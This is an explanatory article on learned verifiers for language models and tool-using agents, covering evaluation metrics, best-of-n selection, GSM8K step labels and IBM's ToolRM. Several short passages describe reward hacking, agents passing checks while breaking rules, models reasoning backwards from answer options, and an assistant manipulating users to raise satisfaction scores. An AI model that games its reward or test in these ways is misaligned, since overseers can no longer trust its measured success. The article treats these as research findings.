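# Learned verifiers for tool-using AI agents, and why software success is harder to label than mathematics

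## What a verifier does and how its quality is measured

A learned verifier is a model trained on attempts with recorded outcomes to judge whether another model's attempt at a task succeeded. Developers use learned verifiers to choose among several attempts at the same task, to select training data, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The method began with mathematics problems, where developers can easily check an attempt against a reference answer. Researchers have since applied it to agents, which are language models that act through software tools such as a code editor or a company's booking system. An agent's work often has no reference answer. Programmers can write tests for it, but a wrong program may pass them and a correct one may fail, so a verifier trained on test results learns from some mislabeled examples.

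### One task, from request to label

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful example in its simulated airline. A customer asks to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline's rules forbid changes to such tickets, so a good agent declines and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

The policy is the language model that decides what to do next. The term comes from reinforcement learning, though Yao and colleagues also use it for the airline's rules. The policy acts by writing messages to the customer and making tool calls. A tool call names a function and gives its arguments, such as the flight, payment method and number of bags for a booking function. The airline's software runs the function and returns a result, which the policy reads before choosing its next action.

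The trajectory is the full record of the attempt. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) writes it as (x, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where x is the request, each a is an action and each o is what came back. At the end, a verifier gives the record a success label of 1 or 0. In the airline simulation, a program produces this label by comparing the final reservation database with the one state that a correct agent would have left, and by searching the agent's messages for any information the customer had asked for. Yao and colleagues concede that passing this check may not be enough for success. An agent could break the company's rules by making the right entry without asking the customer to confirm it, and still earn a 1.

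### Programs, prompted judges and trained models

A verifier is anything that delivers such a verdict, whether a program, a person or a model. Programmed checks are fast, and a few are beyond dispute. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) contrasts proof checkers, which never accept an invalid proof, with unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Unit tests cover only some inputs, so faulty code can pass.

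Many results on software agents come from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes as 500 human-screened issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. A code change succeeds if hidden tests that failed before the fix now pass and tests that passed before still do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because at least 59.4% of 138 audited hard problems had material flaws in their tests or descriptions, and every frontier model examined had seen some of the problems or solutions in training.

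Programs also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. To avoid this, the training set-up in *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on search agents, first applies exact rules (same string, same number, same set of items) and uses a language model only when the rules cannot decide, for example when the answer gives another name for the same company. The language model handles paraphrase and translation, but its verdicts are less stable.

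In that role the language model is a prompted judge, which means it receives instructions for assessing an attempt but has not been trained specifically to do so. Developers make a learned verifier by training a similar model on labelled attempts until its scores separate successes from failures. One reason to do this is to reduce running costs. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) found that prompted judges were accurate on function calls but expensive to run, since the judges they tried had between 70 and 685 billion parameters. However, *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) points out that learned verifiers need costly annotations and may not carry over to an unfamiliar domain. They can also inherit the faults of their labels. Random errors tend to average out over many examples, but if the tests consistently reject one style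 of correct solution, the verifier will learn to reject it too.

Verifiers also differ in how much of the trajectory each score covers. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole attempt, while a process reward model scores each step. Suppose the airline agent first looks up the wrong customer, notices, and then completes the rebooking correctly. An outcome reward model should score the attempt as a success, and a process reward model should mark down the mistaken lookup. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a single outcome score can rank a successful trajectory above a failed one but cannot tell useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones within the same trajectory. Step scores, however, need step labels, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as costly and fine-grained work. A prompted judge can score whole attempts or single steps. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the same method scores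 finished attempts at coding and mathematics problems and chooses among several candidate actions at each step of an agent's task. Success on the agent's task rose with the number of candidates.

### Three uses of a verifier's score

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-n selection, in which the policy makes n attempts, the verifier scores each, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy unchanged but takes n attempts instead of one. It also works only where discarded attempts do no harm. For example, an agent can write eight versions of a code change and discard seven, but it cannot rebook a real passenger eight times to find the best result.

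A developer can also use the scores to filter training data. Agarwal and colleagues collected 16,000 examples of tool use and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different portions of them. The untuned model averaged 54.0% over six test sets. Training on all the examples raised this to 61.0%, training on a random half to 58.4%, and training on the half that their verifier scored highest to 62.5%. The advantage over the random half is clear. The 1.5-point advantage over the full set is weaker evidence, because all of the net gain comes from the two test sets from a single benchmark, API-Bank. Stroebl and colleagues warn that every failed attempt the verifier accepts enters the training set as an example to imitate.

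In reinforcement learning, the score changes the policy directly. The policy makes several attempts at a task, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), weights each attempt by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation (*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, 2026). If one attempt in four scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the success receives a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four score the same, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. A verifier's mistakes do more damage in training than in selection. In best-of-n selection, giving a failed attempt the top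 score affects only one task, but in training it makes the policy more likely to fail the same way again. Over many rounds, the policy may learn to earn high scores without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. A verifier can therefore be good enough for selection and still ruin a training run, as *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) showed with two verifiers for software repair.

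### Precision, recall, AUC and calibration

Suppose a verifier judges 100 attempts, of which 30 succeeded. It accepts 27 of the successes and 7 of the 70 failures. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, here 27 of 34, or 79%. Recall is the share of successes that the verifier accepted, 27 of 30, or 90%. The 7 accepted failures are false positives, and the 3 rejected successes are false negatives.

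Precision depends on the policy as well as the verifier. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, judges 100 attempts at a harder task where only 5 succeed, it accepts an average of 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures. Recall is still 90%, but precision drops to 32%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate of the attempts used to measure it.

Both measures need a yes-or-no verdict, but many verifiers return a graded score and leave the user to choose the threshold. AUC ("area under the curve") needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three failures score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a success and a failure. The success at 0.9 scores above all three failures and the success at 0.4 scores above two, so the AUC is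 5/6, or about 0.83.

An AUC computed over attempts from many tasks can overstate how well a verifier chooses among attempts at one task. The verifier can put many pairs in the right order just by scoring easy tasks high and hard tasks low, which doesn't help it compare attempts at the same task. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a verifier on SWE-bench Verified had an AUC of 0.79 over all attempts together but 0.75 within tasks.

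Calibration concerns the size of the scores. A verifier is calibrated if, among the attempts that it scores at 0.7, 70% succeeded, and likewise at every other score. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this. Shum and colleagues sort the attempts into ten bins by score, take the gap between average score and actual success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight according to its size:

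ECE = Σ (attempts in bin ÷ all attempts) × |success rate in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose a verifier scores 100 attempts, which are split into two bins by score. The 40 attempts in the first bin have an average score of 0.9, but only 24 of them (60%) succeeded, so the gap is 0.3. The 60 attempts in the second bin have an average score of 0.1, and 6 of them (10%) succeeded, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error weights each gap by its bin's share of the attempts, which gives 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.12.

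A verifier can be well calibrated and have a poor AUC, or the reverse. If 30% of attempts succeed and the verifier gives every attempt a score of 0.3, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. If someone halves all the scores of a good verifier, its AUC stays the same but it is no longer calibrated. For some verifiers, calibration is not defined. Agarwal and colleagues train theirs on pairs of function calls, one correct and one incorrect, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful, and a single score does not estimate the chance of success.

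### Choosing one attempt out of eight

We can use the error rates from the first example to calculate how much a verifier helps in selection. A policy makes eight independent attempts at a task, each with a 30% chance of success. The verifier accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. The system picks one accepted attempt at random, or any attempt if the verifier accepts none.

A single attempt is successful and accepted with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and failed and accepted with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The verifier therefore accepts an attempt with probability 0.34, and an accepted attempt is a success with probability 0.27 ÷ 0.34 = 0.794, the precision from before. The verifier rejects all eight attempts with probability 0.66⁸ = 0.036. In the other 96.4% of cases, the system picks an accepted attempt, which contributes 0.964 × 0.794 = 0.766 to the overall success rate. When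 all eight are rejected, the system picks a rejected attempt, which is a success with probability 0.03 ÷ 0.66 = 0.045 and adds 0.036 × 0.045 = 0.002. The total is 0.767, so selection raises the success rate from 30% to about 77%.

A perfect verifier would fail only when all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.7⁸ = 0.058. Its success rate is 94%. Papers call this ceiling pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Shum and colleagues write RM@k for the share on which the attempt that the verifier picked succeeds. The same calculation for other numbers of attempts gives:

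| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Verifier in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 65% |
| 8 | 94% | 77% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% |

The right-hand column can never pass 79.4%. Iyengar proves this in general. If a is the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, the chance of success with N attempts is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), which approaches the precision a/s as N grows. (The formula counts the case with nothing accepted as a failure, which gives 76.6% in the example.) Further attempts can only raise the chance that the verifier accepts something. For the same reason, false positives reduce success more than false negatives do here. Removing every false negative would raise the 77% to 79%, while halving the rate of false positives would raise it to 84%.

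Iyengar shows that when the verifier gives graded scores and the system submits the highest-scoring attempt, the limit becomes the verifier's precision at the very top of the score range. This may be higher or lower than its average precision among accepted attempts, depending on whether its most confident verdicts are also its most reliable.

The example also assumes a single task with a fixed success rate. A policy that averages 30% over a benchmark may solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never, and extra attempts help little with either kind. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

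Uneven difficulty also affects how many attempts are worth making. Stroebl and colleagues sampled 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. They used the benchmark's own unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether solutions were actually correct. They counted a correct submission as a gain and a false positive as a loss. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was finite and often five or fewer. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a passing solution to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong submission was larger than the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

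## Mathematics, where a reference answer supplies the label

A school arithmetic problem has one number as its answer. Once someone has recorded it, a program can use it to label any number of attempted solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used such labels to train a verifier at OpenAI.

### Training on final answers

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that people wrote for the project. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and 7,500 were used for training. Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model, the generator, on written solutions to the training problems. They stopped after two passes through the data because with more training the generator's solutions to a problem became too alike. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled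 a solution correct if its final number matched the reference answer. This produced about 750,000 labelled solutions from 7,500 reference answers. The researchers then trained a second model on these solutions to predict the probability that a solution was correct.

At test time, the system generated 100 solutions to each new problem and chose the one the verifier scored highest, a method called best-of-n selection. The verifier needs reference answers only in training, so it can score solutions to problems that don't have them.

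A generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. By their rough extrapolation, fine-tuning alone would have needed a model of 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) has since reported 93.8% on GSM8K for a 7-billion-parameter model that takes the majority answer of eight solutions.

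Two other findings have held up better. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse signs of quality instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Accuracy also rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. A larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong solution with a very high score, which the system then submits. Taking a vote among the highest-scoring solutions helped. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

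### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The labels contained two kinds of error. The first came from faulty problems. Workers re-solved every problem, and the researchers repaired or discarded those on which the answers disagreed. In a second round on a smaller subset, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. The second kind arose because the program labelled a solution correct even if it reached the right number through a mistake. Cobbe and colleagues show one such solution that their verifier scored low. Measured against the label, the low score is a false negative, although it was appropriate given the flawed reasoning.

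How often a solution reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning depends on how the policy was trained. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, where they had people check the reasoning in correct-answer solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They also compared two learned verifiers. They trained the outcome reward model on 96 sampled solutions per problem, labelled by their final answers. They trained the process reward model on solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake, treating every step before it as correct and the mistake and all later steps as incorrect.

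| How the policy learned | How the system chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
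| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two policies gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one that learned from final answers alone made many more reasoning mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. In one case, the problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model's solution included "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12.

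The figures for flawed reasoning are rough, because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 31.7% if one rater were enough. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is therefore too small to show that step labels made a better verifier. The two models' training also differed in ways that could favour either one. The process reward model had only 1,560 labelled solutions, but it started from the parameters of the outcome reward model, so it had learned from final answers too.

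The outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. They add that this may hold only in domains like mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, for example when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting higher satisfaction.

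Step labels showed a clearer advantage on harder problems. Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 step labels on solutions to problems from MATH, a much harder set than GSM8K. They found process supervision significantly better than outcome supervision, and their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. The two results are compatible, since Uesato and colleagues used easier problems and fewer than 10,000 step labels.

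### Step judgements from outcome labels

Paying people to produce 800,000 labels is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to derive step labels from final answers. One way, which *LeanPRM* traces to a method called Math-Shepherd, is to have a model continue the solution many times from a given step and score the step by the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. This takes a lot of computation, and Fan and colleagues point out that the score doesn't measure whether the step is correct, since a model may recover from a mistaken step and still reach the right answer.

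The TIPS method trains a verifier without making step labels. The verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a solution, reasons about them in writing, marks each step valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It earns a reward of 1 if this prediction matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the whole response, including the step verdicts, although nothing checks those verdicts. The idea is that a model that examines the steps properly will more often be right about the outcome.

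Fan and colleagues give a condition under which this should work. Let R be the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to reason, Z the reasoning that it writes, Y the true validity of each step, D the true outcome, and Pₑ the error rate of the model's predictions of the outcome. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the written reasoning adds about which steps are valid. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning, H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once it is known which steps are valid. Suppose a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong (1 bit of uncertainty) and the model errs on 11% of outcomes (0.5 bits). In mathematics, the validity of the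 steps almost determines the outcome, so the last term is close to zero and the reasoning must carry at least about half a bit about the steps. If the last term were also 0.5, the bound would be zero and guarantee nothing. The bound applies only to the reasoning, so the step verdicts that the model prints could still be wrong.

The experiments support the idea for mathematics. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's F1 score on this test from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, though it was built on a different, older model. The improvement depended on written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had a related Qwen3 model give its verdicts without reasoning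 first, training raised its score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning.

The gain in selection was much smaller. The trained verifier picked a correct solution from eight candidates for 73.3% of problems, averaged over five mathematics test sets. The same model, prompted but not trained, reached 72.8%, a majority vote reached 67.8%, and a perfect verifier would have reached 78.1%. A verifier can thus get far better at locating mistakes while barely improving at picking a solution. For one older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, outcome predictions kept improving during training while step verdicts peaked early and then got worse, which suggests that the model had learned to predict the outcome without checking the steps.

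### A verifier that runs Python

A verifier that only reads a solution has to do the arithmetic itself and can make mistakes. It may also accept a wrong step because the surrounding text is plausible. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a verifier that works through a solution over several turns and can run Python code to check calculations. Its forward check divides the solution into small steps and tests whether each follows from the one before. Its backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets every condition in the problem, which would catch, for example, a negative root given as the length of a fence.

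To train it, the researchers sampled eight solutions per question and dropped the questions on which all eight were right or all eight wrong. A language model then wrote checks of the remaining solutions, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict matched the label. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 15,000 of these checks and continued with reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples, with a reward of +1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for any other. If the label rests on the final answer alone, this reward penalises a verifier for correctly rejecting a solution that reached the right number by luck. The labels can therefore have the same fault as those of 2021, even though the verifier has better tools.

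On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the system had to choose among 128 solutions:

| Verifier | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Strongest outcome reward model, 70 billion parameters | 55.4% |
| Strongest process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason but not trained as a verifier | 72.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues' verifier, 4 billion parameters | 79.0% |

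The abstract gives the new verifier's advantage over outcome reward models as 25.2%, but this figure is the gap in percentage points to a weaker outcome reward model. The most informative comparison is with the prompted Qwen3 model, because it is closest to the model that Zhang and colleagues trained. The advantage over that model is 6.6 points, which combines the effects of training, checking in two directions and using Python. On GSM8K, where the calculations are simple, the new verifier reached 93.3%, below the 95.4% of the 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

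The same tests show that choosing from more solutions can still lower accuracy, as Cobbe and colleagues found. One process reward model, EurusPRM-Stage1, chose correctly on 38.8% of MATH500 problems when given 32 solutions per problem and on 33.8% when given 128. Zhang and colleagues' verifier improved from 73.8% to 79.0% over the same range.

### Answers with more than one correct form

Every final answer in GSM8K is an integer, so a program can compare two answers as strings. Formulas are harder to compare. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They tried math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker that relies on a Python library for symbolic algebra. It rejected −4in where the reference answer had −4ni, and it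 rejected a correct infinite product because the solution used the letter m instead of the reference's n.

To compare the rule-based checker with a language model, OpenAI's o3, the researchers took 200 answers on which the two disagreed: 100 that only the rule-based checker accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two people judged each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both people agreed. The language model was right on 94% of these and the rule-based checker on the other 6%. These percentages don't measure overall accuracy, because the sample excludes answers on which the two checkers agreed. People judged 93 of the 168 answers wrong and 75 right, and o3 made only ten mistakes, so the rule-based checker must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers and rejected at least 65 right ones.

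The choice of checker also matters in reinforcement learning. Aggarwal and colleagues got their best results when a large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the answers, and they consider a strong checker crucial to training on such problems. However, the model sometimes marked answers A and B as equal, and B and C as equal, but A and C as different.

Inconsistent judgments of whether two answers were equal also affected the reference answers. Aggarwal and colleagues had a model write about 383,000 training problems, so no person had solved them. The same model attempted each problem eight times, and after correcting for the inconsistent judgments, they took as the reference any answer that at least five attempts shared. About 249,000 problems passed this and the other filters. Such a reference is wrong whenever the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, and a verifier trained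 on the resulting labels would learn to accept that mistake.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty of comparing answers, but models can use the options to find the correct one. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9% and Qwen3-235B's fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some drop is natural, since choosing an answer is easier than deriving one. But the models had also worked backwards from the options, so a correct letter was weaker evidence that they could solve the problem.

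### Proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare, because the argument itself is the result. Aggarwal and colleagues left proofs out of their benchmark because they wanted to test whether a model can derive mathematical objects such as equations and matrices. A person or model judging a proof has to go through its steps, and must first decide what counts as a wrong step. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step judgements on open-ended problems, counts a step as incorrect if it contains an error or builds on an earlier error. TIPS counts a step as valid if it follows from the steps before it, so a sound deduction from a false lemma would be valid there but incorrect in *Hard2Verify*.

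Proof steps in research mathematics may need a third verdict besides correct and incorrect. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has a model mark each step as verified, flawed or open. A step counts as verified only if every fact it uses has an exact statement with a proof or a precise source, and as flawed only if the model can point to a specific error. All other steps stay open. The model therefore doesn't have to give a yes or no it can't support, but open steps supply no label for training a verifier.

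*LeanPRM* takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary mathematical prose. Lean's check of a formal step is as reliable as any label in this field. The translation between prose and formal language is less reliable, and a formal statement that differs slightly from the prose can give a correct step the wrong label.

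### What made labelling easy

Five properties of the GSM8K problems made their labels easy to produce and mostly correct. The airline agent's task, handling a customer's request to change a basic economy ticket, lacks most of them.

- The reference answer is short. A person writes it once, and it serves for every attempt at the problem.
- Comparison is cheap. A program can match two integers at almost no cost, while two formulas may need a language model and a proof needs a judge for every step.
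- The problem statement is complete. Aggarwal and colleagues had to discard problems that referred to a missing figure or an undefined symbol, because no solution to them could be fairly marked wrong. An airline customer may reveal what he wants only when the agent asks.
- There is no hidden state. The written solution is the whole attempt. The airline agent's messages may look perfect while the reservation database holds the wrong flight.
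- The result has one author. The policy writes every line of a solution, so a wrong answer is its own mistake. A booking also depends on what the customer says and how the airline's software responds, and an attempt can fail because of either.

### The same method on mathematics and on tool use

Fan and colleagues also applied TIPS to agents, which allows a partial comparison between the two domains. They used AgentProcessBench, which measures how often a verifier correctly identifies the first wrong step in trajectories from question answering, general assistant tasks, function calling and customer service. The 4-billion-parameter model that gained 24.9 points on ProcessBench gained 5.4 here, from 43.7% to 49.1%. It gained 7.6 points on the assistant tasks but 0.8 on question answering. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.5 points on average but lost 3.2 on question answering.

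The 24.9 and the 5.4 are not on the same scale, because one is an F1 score and the other an accuracy. Fan and colleagues therefore also divided the improvement in step verdicts by the improvement in outcome predictions. This ratio was higher in mathematics too, but it still mixes the two measures. A matched test would use the same measure, the same number of labelled attempts and policies with similar success rates. It would also have to include software repair, which these experiments left out.

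They attribute this to the loose connection between an agent's steps and its success. An agent can fail without taking a wrong step, because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored without result. In the bound above, this makes H(D | Y, R) large, so a model can learn to predict outcomes without learning much about steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws the same contrast with mathematics, noting that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and that developers must estimate it from the eventual outcome. Function calls are an exception because a developer can compare a call's name and arguments with a reference call, but Agarwal and colleagues found that general-purpose reward models often failed on these too.

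## ToolRM, which learns from correct and incorrect function calls

A function call is the agent output most like the answer to an arithmetic problem, because it is short and has a fixed format. In September 2025, Agarwal and colleagues at IBM introduced FC-RewardBench, a test for verifiers, and ToolRM, a family of learned verifiers. They made both by comparing models' calls with reference calls.

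ToolRM takes the list of available functions, the conversation so far and the policy's proposed next call or calls, and returns one score. Agarwal and colleagues class it as an outcome reward model, although it scores a single response rather than a finished task. ToolRM gives its score before any software runs the call. An airline agent could therefore use best-of-n selection without making extra bookings, by drafting 32 booking calls and sending only the highest-scoring one to the airline's system. But ToolRM can't use the result of the call, such as an error message, to judge whether the call was right.

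### Pairs of calls that differ in a detail

The requests, function lists and correct calls in FC-RewardBench come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues used only its single-turn tasks, in which the model must answer one request without further conversation. They ran 25 language models, ranging from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, on these tasks and collected the calls that did not match the correct ones. They then selected 1,500 of these incorrect calls, at most one per request, and paired each with the correct call. A verifier gets an item right if it picks the correct call, so guessing would score 50%.

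In the pair that they print as an example, the correct call sets the parameter `player_count` to 6 and the wrong call sets it to 5. Another wrong call in the paper shows why such errors are easy to miss. A function for predicting diabetes takes a weight in pounds, a height in inches and a level of activity, and the user asks about a lightly active person who weighs 150 pounds and is 5 feet 10 inches tall. The correct call and the wrong one would be:

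- `diabetes_prediction(weight=150, height=70, activity_level="lightly active")`
- `diabetes_prediction(weight=150, height=68, activity_level="lightly active")`

Both calls are well formed and name the right function. A verifier can only tell them apart by converting the height to inches.

| Error in the wrong call | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameter value | 650 |
| Wrong function name | 403 |
| Wrong number of functions | 245 |
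| Missing optional parameter | 78 |
| Missing required parameter | 45 |
| Wrong parameter type | 43 |
| Unexpected parameter | 21 |
| Wrong output format | 15 |

A program that checked calls against the function's definition could catch several of the rarer errors, such as a missing required parameter or a parameter of the wrong type. It would miss the 650 wrong values, because a height of 68 fits the definition as well as 70 does. Catching those errors requires a verifier that can interpret the request.

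### 180,000 mistakes

Agarwal and colleagues produced the training data in much the same way. They started from public datasets that already contained requests, function lists and reference calls, had 11 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters attempt the requests, and kept one wrong call per request. This gave 85,000 single-turn examples, 85,000 from longer dialogues and 10,000 in which the right response was to make no call because none of the available functions could serve the request. No person labelled the examples, and the mistakes are ones that models really make, which would be hard to invent by hand.

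The 11 models may have seen these public datasets in training, in which case they could have reproduced the reference calls from memory and made few mistakes. To prevent this, the researchers replaced function and parameter names with random strings and reordered the entries in each function's definition. A model then had to use the descriptions to work out what each function was for.

The verifiers are Qwen2.5 models with the next-word prediction layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The description of the experiments lists three sizes, 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but the abstract and the online summary by Agarwal and colleagues give the smallest as 1.7 billion.

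ToolRM was trained on mistakes made by five sizes of Qwen2.5 and IBM's Granite-20b. The same six models produced 1,088 of the 1,500 wrong calls in FC-RewardBench, including 687 from the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The requests in the benchmark differ from those in the training data, but the overlap still favours ToolRM because its competitors were not trained on these models' typical mistakes.

### The pairwise loss

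ToolRM learns from pairs. Let r₊ be its score for the correct call and r₋ its score for the wrong call to the same request. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into preferences, takes the probability that the first call is the better one to be

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₊ − r₋))

Training adjusts the verifier's parameters to reduce the loss

−ln p + 0.01 × (r₊ + r₋)²

Suppose the correct call scores 1.5 and the wrong call 0.5. The difference is 1, so p is 0.73 and the first term of the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, p would be 0.27 and the term 1.31. If the correct call scored 4 points higher than the wrong one, p would be 0.98 and the term only 0.02. Training concentrates on pairs that the verifier still gets wrong, because it pushes the two scores apart with a force proportional to 1 − p. This is 0.73 for the swapped scores, 0.27 for the original scores and 0.02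 for the 4-point gap.

The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 11.5 and 10.5 give the same value as 1.5 and 0.5. The second term, called reward centring, is a penalty that keeps the scores around zero. It adds 4.84 to the loss for scores of 11.5 and 10.5, 0.04 for 1.5 and 0.5, and nothing for 0.5 and −0.5. Agarwal and colleagues print this term with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises, which would drive the scores away from zero. But they say the term is there to centre the scores, so it must work as a penalty.

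Centring matters when someone uses ToolRM to compare calls that answer different requests. The first term never compares such calls, so it allows every call for one request to score above every call for another. With the penalty, the two scores in each training pair tend to lie on either side of zero, so a positive score is some evidence that a call is correct, although it isn't a probability.

### Results on single calls

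Agarwal and colleagues compared ToolRM with eight general-purpose reward models and six large language models prompted as judges. The reward models had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and all had scored high on a well-known test of reward models for ordinary text. Their results here were uneven and mostly worse than those of the judges, which all scored above 80%. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of ToolRM beat all of these models, and the 1.5-billion version beat GPT-OSS-120B, a judge about 80 times its size. The judges had an easier task in one way, because they saw the correct and incorrect calls side by side, while ToolRM scored each call separately.

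A test like FC-RewardBench is only useful if it predicts how well a verifier selects calls in practice. The researchers had 11 verifiers each choose among 32 calls from each of six policies on five benchmarks, then correlated the resulting accuracy with the verifiers' FC-RewardBench scores. The correlation averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 across policies. This is high enough to screen out poor verifiers with little computation. However, three of the 11 verifiers were versions of ToolRM, which did well on both measures, and a few points far from the rest can produce a high correlation even if the test ranks the other eight badly.

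The gains from selection were largest for the weakest policies. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 39.5% on API-Bank (counted as two benchmarks), ToolAlpaca, NexusRaven and Seal-Tools when it answered once. When ToolRM-14B chose among 32 of its answers, the average rose to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that Qwen3-32B reached with one answer. The paper's figure of "up to 25%" refers to this gain of 24.9 percentage points. The comparison with Qwen3-32B favors the smaller model, though, because it leaves out the compute that a 14-billion-parameter verifier needs to score 32 candidates per request. Among larger policies, Qwen3-8B rose by 6.8 points to 70.5%, and the 32-billion-parameter model in Salesforce's xLAM-2 family, built for function calling, rose by only 2.1 points.

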